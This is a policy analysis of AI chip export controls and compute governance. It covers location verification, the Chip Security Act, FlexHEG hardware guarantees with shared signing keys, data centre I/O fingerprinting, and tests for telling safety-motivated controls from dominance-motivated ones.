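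*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that locating chips by signal timing is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. IAPS also thinks a software-only version is feasible and relatively cheap. If so, manufacturers may be able to add it without redesigning their chips. That would be convenient for regulators, but it would also show how much a manufacturer can change through software alone.

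A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore cannot detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they should be. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but a regulator looking for smuggled chips needs only occasional checks.

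A missing or slow reply is also weak evidence of smuggling. If 1% of a million legally held chips failed a check because of network faults, 10,000 would come under suspicion. Their owners would have to answer questions if the mechanism only reported failures, but if it disabled chips automatically, a hospital or bank could lose its computing power because of a bad connection.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

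Supporters of location checks say that ordinary enforcement is failing. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from CSET, the Georgetown think tank whose former staff helped shape US chip policy, examines whether the checks would help. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, and cited an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were about as powerful as H100s, they supplied roughly half as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

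The figure is not CSET's own, and any such estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum, but researchers have to guess how much smuggling is undetected. If half is undetected, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is, it is ten times as much. Individual cases can be large. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

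Feldgoise explained that most American AI chips are made abroad and often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom might divert them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to follow these chains. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the bureau's resources "extremely constrained".

CSET compared five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It found that only physical inspections and geolocation by signal timing were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one.

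Feldgoise still said that signal timing had "serious limitations". It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. He recommended physical inspections as a supplement. Inspections are more visible to the host government, which can object to them, whereas an American company could time signals from a Malaysian data centre without asking Malaysia.

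### The H20 dispute

Chinese officials turned suspicion of such mechanisms into a public dispute in 2025. Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April, then said in July that sales could resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

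Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors through which anyone could access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they also had no kill switches or spyware. He argued that the chips should never have such functions, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them.

The regulator published no technical evidence for its allegation, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor in the H20. One could still exist, since outsiders cannot fully inspect Nvidia's firmware. But Chinese officials had a commercial reason to make the allegation, because they wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and soon discouraged them from buying the H20.

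In August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Officials chose shipments they thought likely to end up in China illegally. The trackers showed that the US government would track chips without telling the buyers, but they are not evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

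The bill that worried the regulator was probably the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced that May. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asked whether measures of this kind would preserve global trust in American technology. The H20 dispute suggests that even proposing them can damage that trust, since Chinese officials had a plausible reason for suspicion before any American law required such a mechanism.

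Nvidia has since accepted more tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor their chips and that could indicate which country the chips are in. Nearly a year later it made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software can track processors for US government audits. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported the requirement as part of a wider compliance programme, just before Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress. Customers know about this requirement, unlike a backdoor, but it confirms the Chinese regulator's suspicion that Nvidia could be drawn into tracking chips for Washington.

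### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which need not be inside the chip. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose among the options, which include signal timing.

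The committee's version gives the government more time than the original bill did.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| A rule on reporting tampering and failed checks | 180 days | One year |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the department thinks them appropriate | The department must require them | The department may require them within two years of the assessment |

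If the Act became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until late 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training and campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks this is far too slow. The first deadline is more realistic. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several checks that the government could introduce in about a year.

The Act covers chips sent to or moved within any foreign country, so chips sent to a data centre in Britain would need a mechanism, unlike those used in Texas. This is normal for an export law, but it means that foreigners, including allies, would bear most of the loss of privacy, while an American agency would receive the reports.

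Support for the bill grew after reports linked Huang to a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. In November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, described "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also backs the bill, and wants every exported chip to carry a tag showing its destination country. One paper supporting the bill, ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), was co-written by a location-verification company.

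The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later decision to require tracking software abroad makes Foster's account more believable.

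By 4 December the Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, had just given it. Congress had not yet published the bill's final text.

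In its March form, the Act strengthens the charge of hegemony only slightly. It would let Washington know more about where chips are, but it would not require a built-in way to stop them. Critics have better reason to worry about what could follow. The department could require stronger mechanisms later, and Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, with a system verifying the licence before the chip could connect. Such a law would give Washington power over chips that foreign companies had already bought, even if no official ever refused a licence.

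### Could tracking replace broad bans?

Supporters of location verification argue that it would give other countries more access to chips. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, says BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser rules, which allow smuggling. If BIS could check where chips were, it could approve more exports and concentrate on suspicious ones.

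This is a good argument when BIS restricts a country because it fears smuggling. Since November 2026, a Malaysian company has needed a licence for advanced chips because BIS thinks too many of them leave Malaysia for China. If the company could show that its chips were still in Malaysia, much of the reason for the licence would disappear. The company might reasonably prefer a location check to waiting months for permission. Verification wouldn't help a company in Shanghai in this way, because its location is the reason for the restriction.

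The Center for AI Safety's other reasons are less reassuring to foreign buyers. It says verification would keep American AI "dominant globally", and that the Act would ensure the United States keeps control of its chips. This is unusually direct support for the critics' claim about legitimation, since an organisation devoted to AI safety is presenting American control as a benefit in itself. Foreign governments can read this wording too, even if the Center chose it to persuade Congress.

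Congress is also adding tracking to new restrictions, at least for China. Another measure due to go into the defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. For the promise of wider access to be credible, the US government would have to commit itself to several things in advance:

- **Access in return for verification.** It would publish a standard and exempt any company that met it from the licence requirements and caps that exist to prevent smuggling, wherever the company had its headquarters.
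- **Equal treatment.** American-owned data centres abroad would face the same checks as their local competitors.
- **No added restrictions.** Neither the government nor the manufacturer could use an update to make a chip that reports its location into one that needs permission to run.
- **Limits on the data.** Officials could use location records to investigate smuggling, but not to help American companies or put pressure on governments in unrelated disputes.
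- **A fair hearing.** A company whose chips failed a check could explain why before losing access to new ones.

A promise from BIS alone would offer little assurance, given how quickly it changed course after the AI Diffusion Rule and its May 2026 guidance to data centre operators. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse, and a contract or treaty could add a penalty for breaking the promise.

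The commitment not to add restrictions is the hardest to enforce, because the manufacturer would still hold the signing keys. Foreign buyers would need either a way to inspect each update and refuse harmful ones, or a share in the keys.

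## Could chip controls be designed so that no one country commands them?

Several researchers have proposed dividing the power of a chip's signing keys among governments, or checking compliance with an AI agreement without giving anyone power over the chips. These proposals are mostly meant for a future in which major governments believe advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

### A processor that anyone can inspect

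The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything going in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

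The guarantee processor could verify claims. For example, it could confirm that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large training run unless the model passed a safety test. A developer could refuse to verify a claim and accept the consequences, but could not opt out of an enforced rule.

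*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says there may be no institution that every government would trust with a detailed view of its AI programme. The processor would take that institution's place, so its makers would have to publish the design and code so that buyers and rival governments could examine them.

Rules would change through software updates, which the processor would accept only if enough of the agreed parties had signed them. Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip with expired software would lock, so that owners couldn't avoid a new rule by never installing the update.

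Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish rules that bind every user equally from discretionary powers, such as an authority's power to refuse one user an operating licence. They suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused.

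### Nine keys in three blocs

Suppose that nine governments each hold one key, and that they form three blocs of three that usually vote together. If there are n key-holders and an update needs k signatures, the number of holders who must refuse in order to block it is:

n − k + 1

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block | Two blocs together (6 keys) | One bloc alone (3 keys) |
|---|---|---|---|
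| 5 | 5 | Can overrule the third | Cannot block a change |
| 7 | 3 | Need one more key | Can block any change |

Suppose a new training method turns out to be dangerous and the key-holders want to ban it within days. With a threshold of five, two blocs can sign the ban immediately, even if the third objects and one of their own members hesitates. But the same two blocs could just as easily pass an unfair rule, such as one that slows the type of chip the third bloc mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

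With a threshold of seven, the third bloc has that veto as long as its three members vote together. It can use the veto to stop an unfair rule, but also to delay the ban while it bargains, or to block the ban because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. The rules can therefore tighten only as quickly as the bloc least worried about the risk allows.

If updates expire and the key-holders cannot agree on a new one in time, every chip locks, so a bloc with a veto could demand concessions as the deadline approached. Aarne and Petrie propose letting fewer key-holders extend the existing rules than are needed to change them. For example, changing a rule might require seven signatures, but extending it only five. The chips would then keep running during a dispute, but the dangerous training method would still be allowed.

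Even a unanimous ban would not take effect on every chip at once. If updates expire after three months, an owner who has just installed the old version can use it for almost three months more. Tightening the rules within days would require updates that expire within days, and every chip owner would then depend on a constant supply of new signatures.

With such short updates, five holders could be allowed to impose an emergency rule for 30 days, and extending it could require seven. The chip would only have to count signatures and check dates, which is much easier than judging whether a rule is fair. Two blocs could still abuse this power for a month, and the agreement would have to stop them from renewing the same rule indefinitely.

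### Checking a data centre from outside the chip

Rivals may never fully trust the same chip. Someone could hide a flaw in its design, alter the silicon at the factory or swap a component during packaging, and no software update could repair the damage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring a data centre's cables instead:

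1. A gateway device sits on every cable that connects the AI cluster to the outside world.
2. It turns the data passing through into hashes, short codes that would come out differently if anyone altered the data.
3. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the work the operator declared without showing it to the inspectors.

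A simple optical splitter on the inspectors' line gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

Random checks can be effective even if inspectors examine a tiny part of the traffic. If an operator misreports one record in 1,000, the chance that 3,200 checks will find at least one false record is:

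1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

The gateway makes it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out unnoticed, but does not directly stop the computation. Inspectors would still have to watch the building for hidden cables. The device is only a design so far, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six possible "layers" of verification, each a complete set of checks. Governments could combine several, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the agreement.

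This approach is less open to the charge of hegemony than FlexHEG with enforced rules, because other governments can learn what a data centre is doing but cannot turn it off.

### A registry and its blind spot

None of these devices helps with an undeclared data centre. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to keep a registry of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would make random visits to check that chips were still with their registered owners and that factories were not producing unregistered ones. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose adding production quotas, export controls and limits built into the chips. Together these would create a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop training runs above an agreed size.

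*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and finds that most concentrate on chips already under supervision. New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them, but existing chips are harder. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch could identify which companies owned 15.7 million of them. A determined international search would find more, but satellites may miss sites that use less than 10 megawatts, which is enough to run about 10,000 H100s.

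If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less compute, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other parts of the system did.

The search would also depend on the most powerful states. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres and report them to the international body. The United States has some of the best satellites and spies, so even a neutral body might investigate mainly the countries that Washington suspected.

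### Access in return for limits

A country has more reason to accept supervision if it gets something in return. Ansari describes a proposed international organisation that would widen access to AI. It is modelled partly on Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, and partly on the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The bank keeps reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. An equivalent for compute would need its own data centres, in places where no single supplier could shut them down.

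FlexHEG would also let a developer install a model on another country's chips so that the country could use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. The developer could not later withdraw the model. With such a copy, Indian banks could have kept using Anthropic's models when the US government cut off foreigners in June 2026, if the key-holders had kept the chips running.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Sebastian Mallaby proposes a bargain modeled on nuclear nonproliferation. The United States and China would agree to stop the release of powerful open-weight models, then help supply AI to every country that accepted the same limit. Mallaby thinks the two could "pretty much impose" this because other countries depend on them for AI. Two countries would then command the system instead of one. A country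 such as Brazil would gain a supply of AI but lose the open models that protect it from being cut off.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in Biden's National Security Council, replied that officials had considered cooperating with China to stop the spread of dangerous AI before the 2022 controls. He recalled that they rejected the idea because they thought managing the technology jointly was much riskier than having a large American lead. He said they also believed that Chinese officials saw arms control as a way for Americans to weaken rivals, as they had weakened the Soviet Union.

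### How ready is the technology?

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor the use of compute, verify claims about that use or enforce rules, and rates how ready each one is. Some have several ratings because they come in simple and advanced versions. The table gives examples.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records | Physical inspection | Export controls |
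| Near-term | Chip registry | Remote checks using existing security features | Limits on networks between chips, outside the chip |
| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip | FlexHEG | Off-switches built into the chip |
| Speculative | None | Shared cryptographic control of training runs | Network limits built into the chip |

The mechanisms that a treaty among many countries would most need are generally the least ready. Nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs, and anyone designing one would still have to decide what happens when a key-holder fails to respond. These readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further ahead.

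Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, they would be in wide use by late 2031 at the earliest. Ansari thinks chip manufacturing could become too widely distributed for such controls by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, FlexHEG will arrive years too late to govern that step. Governments would have to begin with inspections, registries and cruder devices such as seals and cameras.

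Some of the obstacles are political. Ansari considers remote disabling to be at the research and development stage technically but speculative politically, because many states would refuse to give one authority so much leverage over them. The strongest checks also tend to reveal the most about what companies and governments are computing, and large AI companies or repressive governments could misuse the system. Ansari argues that better engineering alone cannot remove these objections.

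### How neutral would the system be?

A published chip design can still hide deliberate flaws. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two public encryption standards. They suggest that rival states could design the guarantee processor together and justify every choice. They also suggest an alternative in which two blocs each supply a processor and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could trust this second arrangement unless the blocs colluded.

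However, the first designs would probably be American. Petrie and colleagues imagine US export controls creating demand for secure chips, the US government then requiring them in some foreign data centres, and international review following. They had in mind the AI Diffusion Rule, which has since been dropped, but the Chip Security Act could have a similar effect. Other governments would then be reviewing an American design already in use on their territory.

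A factory could also make something different from the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc in the factories, sending chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and examining about one in 1,000 finished devices in great detail. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the detailed examination would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With ten altered devices, the chance falls to about 1%. A single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, so the earlier checks would have to work well too.

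Even perfect inspection would not change who controls the supply of chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can stop TSMC from shipping an advanced chip regardless of who wrote its firmware. If it allowed exports only of chips with FlexHEG, a Brazilian company could inspect every line of code and find nothing that favoured anyone. The United States would still have imposed the mechanism, because the company would have almost no other frontier chips to buy.

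Who holds the keys matters as much as how many signatures are required. Aarne and Petrie expect the keys to go to major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing a collective vote. They also discuss baseline rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would permit small-scale computing whatever the key-holders decided. These rules would protect a country like Kenya better than a small share of one vote, but Aarne and Petrie think they would be very hard to build into early versions.

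The right to leave would be the most unequal part of the system. A state that makes its own AI chips could leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones. The United States and its allies could do this with the best chips, and China with weaker ones. If Malaysia left, however, the key-holders could let its chips lock when their software expired. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. This would make leaving about equally hard for everyone, but the states with the most leverage would have to agree to give it up.

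### What the nuclear regime achieved

The nuclear regime shows that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology. More than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, only about nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. Part of the credit belongs to American and Soviet protection, which gave many allies less reason to build their own. But the IAEA has also made weapons programmes harder to hide by accounting for nuclear material, visiting facilities, taking environmental samples and studying satellite images. McGuire adds that the United States and Russia quietly cooperated on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

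Chips are harder to police than nuclear material in some ways. They give off no radiation that border guards could detect, and anyone who steals an AI model can copy it. The nuclear regime also took decades to build.

India has long objected that the nuclear non-proliferation system permanently divides countries into those allowed nuclear weapons and those that are not. Inspection and enforcement are also unequal. The IAEA inspects all the declared nuclear material of members without weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. The agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the same five have vetoes. An AI agreement would have the same inequalities if inspectors could enter data centres in Malaysia but not in Texas, or if the countries with the most compute could block any finding against themselves.

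FlexHEG could in principle be fairer than the nuclear regime, because the same rule would run on every chip, including those of the leading developers. But countries might leave such a regime. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

### Would a treaty punish the countries that kept it?

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that authoritarian states would probably stay out of an AI agreement, or break it when it suited them, and could catch up while the United States complied. They accept that inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons, which need scarce and bulky components. But they think inspectors monitoring AI would need access to models, data and code that no government or company would allow.

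The last point is weaker than it looks, because devices such as the gateway are designed to verify claims without revealing the underlying data. Cheating is a more serious problem, and chips that enforce rules could make it worse, because a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could use its own chips without limits while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, since a state that detected cheating could immediately abandon the limits too.

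They also estimate when cheating would pay. In their model, two rivals each value a working agreement at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Neither gains by cheating if:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe in a race) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state should cheat only if cheating would give it more than about a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56%.

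The model treats the two sides as evenly matched, which the United States and China are not. If American officials thought they had a 90% chance of winning after breaking an agreement, and valued winning at 1.5, they would prefer to keep the agreement only if they put the risk of catastrophe above about 26%. McBride and Thierer worry mainly about cheating by authoritarian states, but by this reasoning the country with the larger lead has more reason to cheat. A Chinese negotiator could therefore raise the same objection about the United States.

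## How can a safety-motivated control be told from a dominance-motivated one?

Officials' stated reasons for a chip control are weak evidence of their priorities, because those who fear AI-designed weapons and those who want American companies to stay ahead will both cite national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its press release for the November 2026 rule that the United States was committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from threatening US security.

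US law allows this mixture, and a control aimed at dominance can be legal. The purposes that Congress listed in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing terrorism and protecting human rights. They also include preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States and strengthening its defence industry. Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that the law treats economic as well as military considerations as part of national security.

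A more useful test is which aim officials would choose when safety and dominance conflict. They put safety first if they would give up some national advantage to reduce a danger, and dominance first if they would accept more danger to keep that advantage.

### Which features are informative?

Both kinds of official would restrict sales of the best chips to China, so the fact that they did so reveals almost nothing about their priorities. A feature is informative only if one kind of official is more likely to produce it than the other. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

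likelihood ratio = chance of the feature if safety comes first ÷ chance of the feature if dominance comes first

Multiplying the odds that safety comes first by this ratio gives the new odds. The percentages in this example are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Chance if safety comes first | Chance if dominance comes first | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials cite national security | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
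| The control restricts China | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Buyers can get a waiver by paying | 5% | 30% | 0.17 |
| Officials name a fall in danger that would end the control | 40% | 10% | 4 |

Suppose someone starts by thinking that officials are equally likely to put safety or dominance first. Learning that the officials cited national security and restricted China raises the chance that safety comes first from 50% to 51%. Learning that they also sell waivers lowers it to 15%.

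The absence of a feature can be much less informative than its presence. On these numbers, 95% of safety-first controls and 70% of dominance-first controls would have no waiver for sale, a ratio of about 1.4, so finding no such waiver would raise the estimated probability that a control is safety-first only from 51% to 59%. A stated condition for ending a control is good evidence of concern for safety, but a missing one is weak evidence against it, because even careful officials often leave it out.

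The results depend on the percentages. Someone who thought safety-minded officials would sell waivers 20% of the time would end up at 41% instead of 15%. Nobody has a set of chip controls with known motives from which to measure these percentages. The ratios also cannot simply be multiplied when features share a cause. For example, a single decision to base a licence requirement on where a company has its headquarters may both ignore the company's conduct and favour American companies.

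### Standards in trade law and the courts

Trade lawyers have long faced a similar problem, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a country break its trade commitments to protect its security, and a government could abuse this exception to protect its industries. The exception, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (reproduced by the Cato Institute), covers action that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or come during a war or another "emergency in international relations".

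A WTO panel first ruled on the national security exception in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods in transit across Russia. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. Of the WTO members that commented, only the United States agreed, according to HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019).

The panel disagreed. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency, but let Russia judge what its security required, provided Russia acted in good faith. Good faith required Russia to describe the security interest well enough to show that it was real (Allen & Overy, *WTO issues ruling on Russian sanctions on Ukraine*). The restrictions also had to meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting that interest (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2019).

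Russia won the dispute. According to the Canadian Bar Association, its account of the emergency was evasive, but the panel found it "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war. The trade analyst Simon Lester nevertheless told Law360 that the panel seemed to be warning governments against "disguised protectionism". That warning may be weak, because the panel ruled for Russia even though *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for its restrictions. The paper leaves open whether panels should demand more proof in disputes further from war.

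A challenge to US chip controls would be such a dispute. The panel counted "heightened tension or crisis" as an emergency but not mere "political or economic differences", and the rivalry between the United States and China lies between the two. The United States could instead rely on the clause about military supplies, although many of the chips go to civilian companies. If either clause applied, the controls would probably be plausible enough to pass, because advanced chips help to design weapons. But a control aimed mainly at dominance would pass for the same reason.

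When a government restricts people's rights, courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union use proportionality review. They ask whether the government has a legitimate aim, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. The question about less restrictive measures is the most useful for judging chip controls. An official concerned only with safety has no reason to impose a heavier burden than safety requires, but one who wants dominance may gain from the extra burden on a rival.

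No court reviews US chip controls in this way, and American courts generally uphold export decisions, as Cremean explains. But the Export Control Reform Act commits the United States to using controls only as far as necessary for its security and foreign policy. When officials control an emerging technology, they must also consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. These questions help to identify ineffective controls, but they don't reveal the motive, because a control that works can serve either safety or dominance.

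### Eight tests

The following tests apply these standards to features on which the two kinds of official are likely to differ.

1. **Have officials named a harm?** They should explain who might do what, and how the chips would help. Losing technological leadership is not a harm in this sense, unless officials explain what danger would follow. Naming a harm costs nothing, so passing this test is weak evidence of a concern for safety.
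2. **Are the limits proportionate to that harm?** A limit meant to prevent a danger should depend on what a given amount of compute can do. One that rises whenever Americans buy more chips protects a lead instead.
3. **Do the conditions depend on conduct, not nationality?** A company that guards its chips, checks its customers and accepts inspections is a smaller risk than one that does none of these things. An official building a bloc of friendly countries has more reason to ask where the company is from.
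4. **Do the government's own companies have equal duties?** If an activity is dangerous abroad it is usually dangerous at home too, so officials who fear it should want the same duties for their own companies.
5. **Is there room for harmless uses?** A hospital that uses AI to read scans endangers nobody. Stopping it does nothing for safety, but it could help an official who wants a rival's whole economy to fall behind.
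6. **Do officials refuse to waive the control for payment or trade concessions?** Money does not make a chip less dangerous, and neither do cheaper metals. BIS suspended its affiliates rule for a year after trade talks in which China suspended its rare earth restrictions, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) records. A concession that itself reduced the danger, such as letting inspectors into data centres, would be a good reason to relax a control.
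7. **Can outsiders review it?** A court, a legislature or an international body should be able to examine the evidence and change the result. Officials who believe that their evidence of danger is good have less to fear from this.
8. **Have officials said what would end the control?** A danger can pass, for example because developers improve their safeguards, but a lead is worth keeping for as long as possible. The condition should therefore concern the danger and not the size of the lead.

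The table applies the tests to five sets of US rules or proposed rules and to FlexHEG, a proposal for chips that enforce jointly agreed rules. The assessments cover their published terms, not how officials apply them. The FlexHEG assessment assumes that rival governments adopt the chips together and share the keys.

| Test | October 2022 controls | AI Diffusion Rule | H200 licensing | November 2026 rule | Chip Security Act | FlexHEG |
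|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Pass: weapons and surveillance | Pass: weapons, stolen models and accidents | Fail: cites superiority and leadership | Pass: weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation | Partly: smuggling, but not what the chips would do | Partly: the agreement must name one |
| Proportionate limits | Partly: fixed limits, loosely tied to weapons | Partly: aimed at huge clusters, but kept half of US firms' compute at home | Fail: rises with American purchases | Partly: spares small users, but the limit is low | Pass: at first, only checks for diversion | Pass: can target only large or untested training runs |
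| Conduct, not nationality | Fail: covers all of China | Partly: security conditions, but different limits by nationality | Partly: customer checks, but harsher terms for Chinese firms abroad | Fail: depends on headquarters | Pass: same duty in every foreign country | Pass: same rules on every chip |
| Equal duties at home | Fail: no limits on US firms' own compute | Fail: no safety tests for US developers | Fail: American buyers come first | Partly: rental limit covers US firms, five-country licence does not | Fail: exempts chips used in the US | Pass: covers leading developers |
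| Harmless uses | Fail: presumption of denial above the limits | Pass: small orders and open models | Pass: civilian buyers can apply | Pass: exempts recommendation systems | Pass: legal users keep computing | Partly: protection for small users is hard to build |
| No waiver for payment or trade | Partly: none at first, but later deals loosened the controls | Pass: no payment | Fail: 25% for the US government | Pass: no payment | Pass: no payment | Partly: a state could trade its veto for concessions |
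| Outside review | Fail: comments only after the controls began | Partly: comments before most duties began | Fail: laboratories check chips, not the policy | Fail: comments only after the rule began | Partly: Congress debates it, but officials choose the mechanism | Pass: rivals can inspect the design |
| Condition for ending it | Fail: none | Fail: no stated route to the first tier | Fail: none | Fail: provides for adding countries, but sets no standard for removal | Unclear: Congress has not published the final text | Partly: key-holders can loosen rules, but no set condition |

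### What separates the measures

Counting how many tests the controls pass would be misleading because some tests are much more informative than others. The lack of conditions for ending the controls, for example, is weak evidence of motive, because safety-motivated and dominance-motivated officials both often omit them. BIS's habit of inviting comments late is also weak evidence, because the Export Control Reform Act lets the bureau issue any export rule without prior notice and comment, as it pointed out in the H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026).

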